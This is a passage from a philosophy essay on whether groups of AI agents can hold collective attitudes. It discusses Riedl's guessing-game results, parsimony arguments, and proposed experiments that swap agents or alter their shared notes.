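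A positive result rules out the simplest individualist explanation, which adds up what each agent contributes separately, much as the voting results rule out Quinton's view of group attitudes. But it does not rule out an explanation that considers the agents together. The group's error is the sum of the guesses minus the target, so it adds no information once the target and all the guesses are known. Similarly, the two coins together determine the prize without a third thing that registers whether they match.

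The group's error is not a belief either. Riedl says that his results do not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, and that similar structures arise in very simple systems. The agents in his game also all respond to the same announcement of "too high" or "too low", and this shared signal could coordinate them as a price coordinates buyers.

Whether Rupert's argument applies here depends on how we describe the agents. If we say they coordinated because each thought about what the others would do, we have already attributed thoughts to them, and a group thought would need to explain something theirs did not. But if we describe only their calculations, parsimony gives us no reason to attribute thoughts to the individual agents rather than to the group.

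Groups of AI agents would also allow experiments that are impractical with human committees. Suppose that ten agents have agreed to design a program that runs on slow computers. Researchers could replace all ten with different models partway through, keep the shared notes, and see whether the new agents apply the decision to questions the notes do not cover. They could also change the decision in the notes and restart the original agents from the same point. If the agents followed the altered notes, the notes would explain their behavior. If they noticed that the new decision conflicted with the rest of the project, corrected it, and kept designing for slow computers, a critic would have to show that each agent had worked this out for itself.
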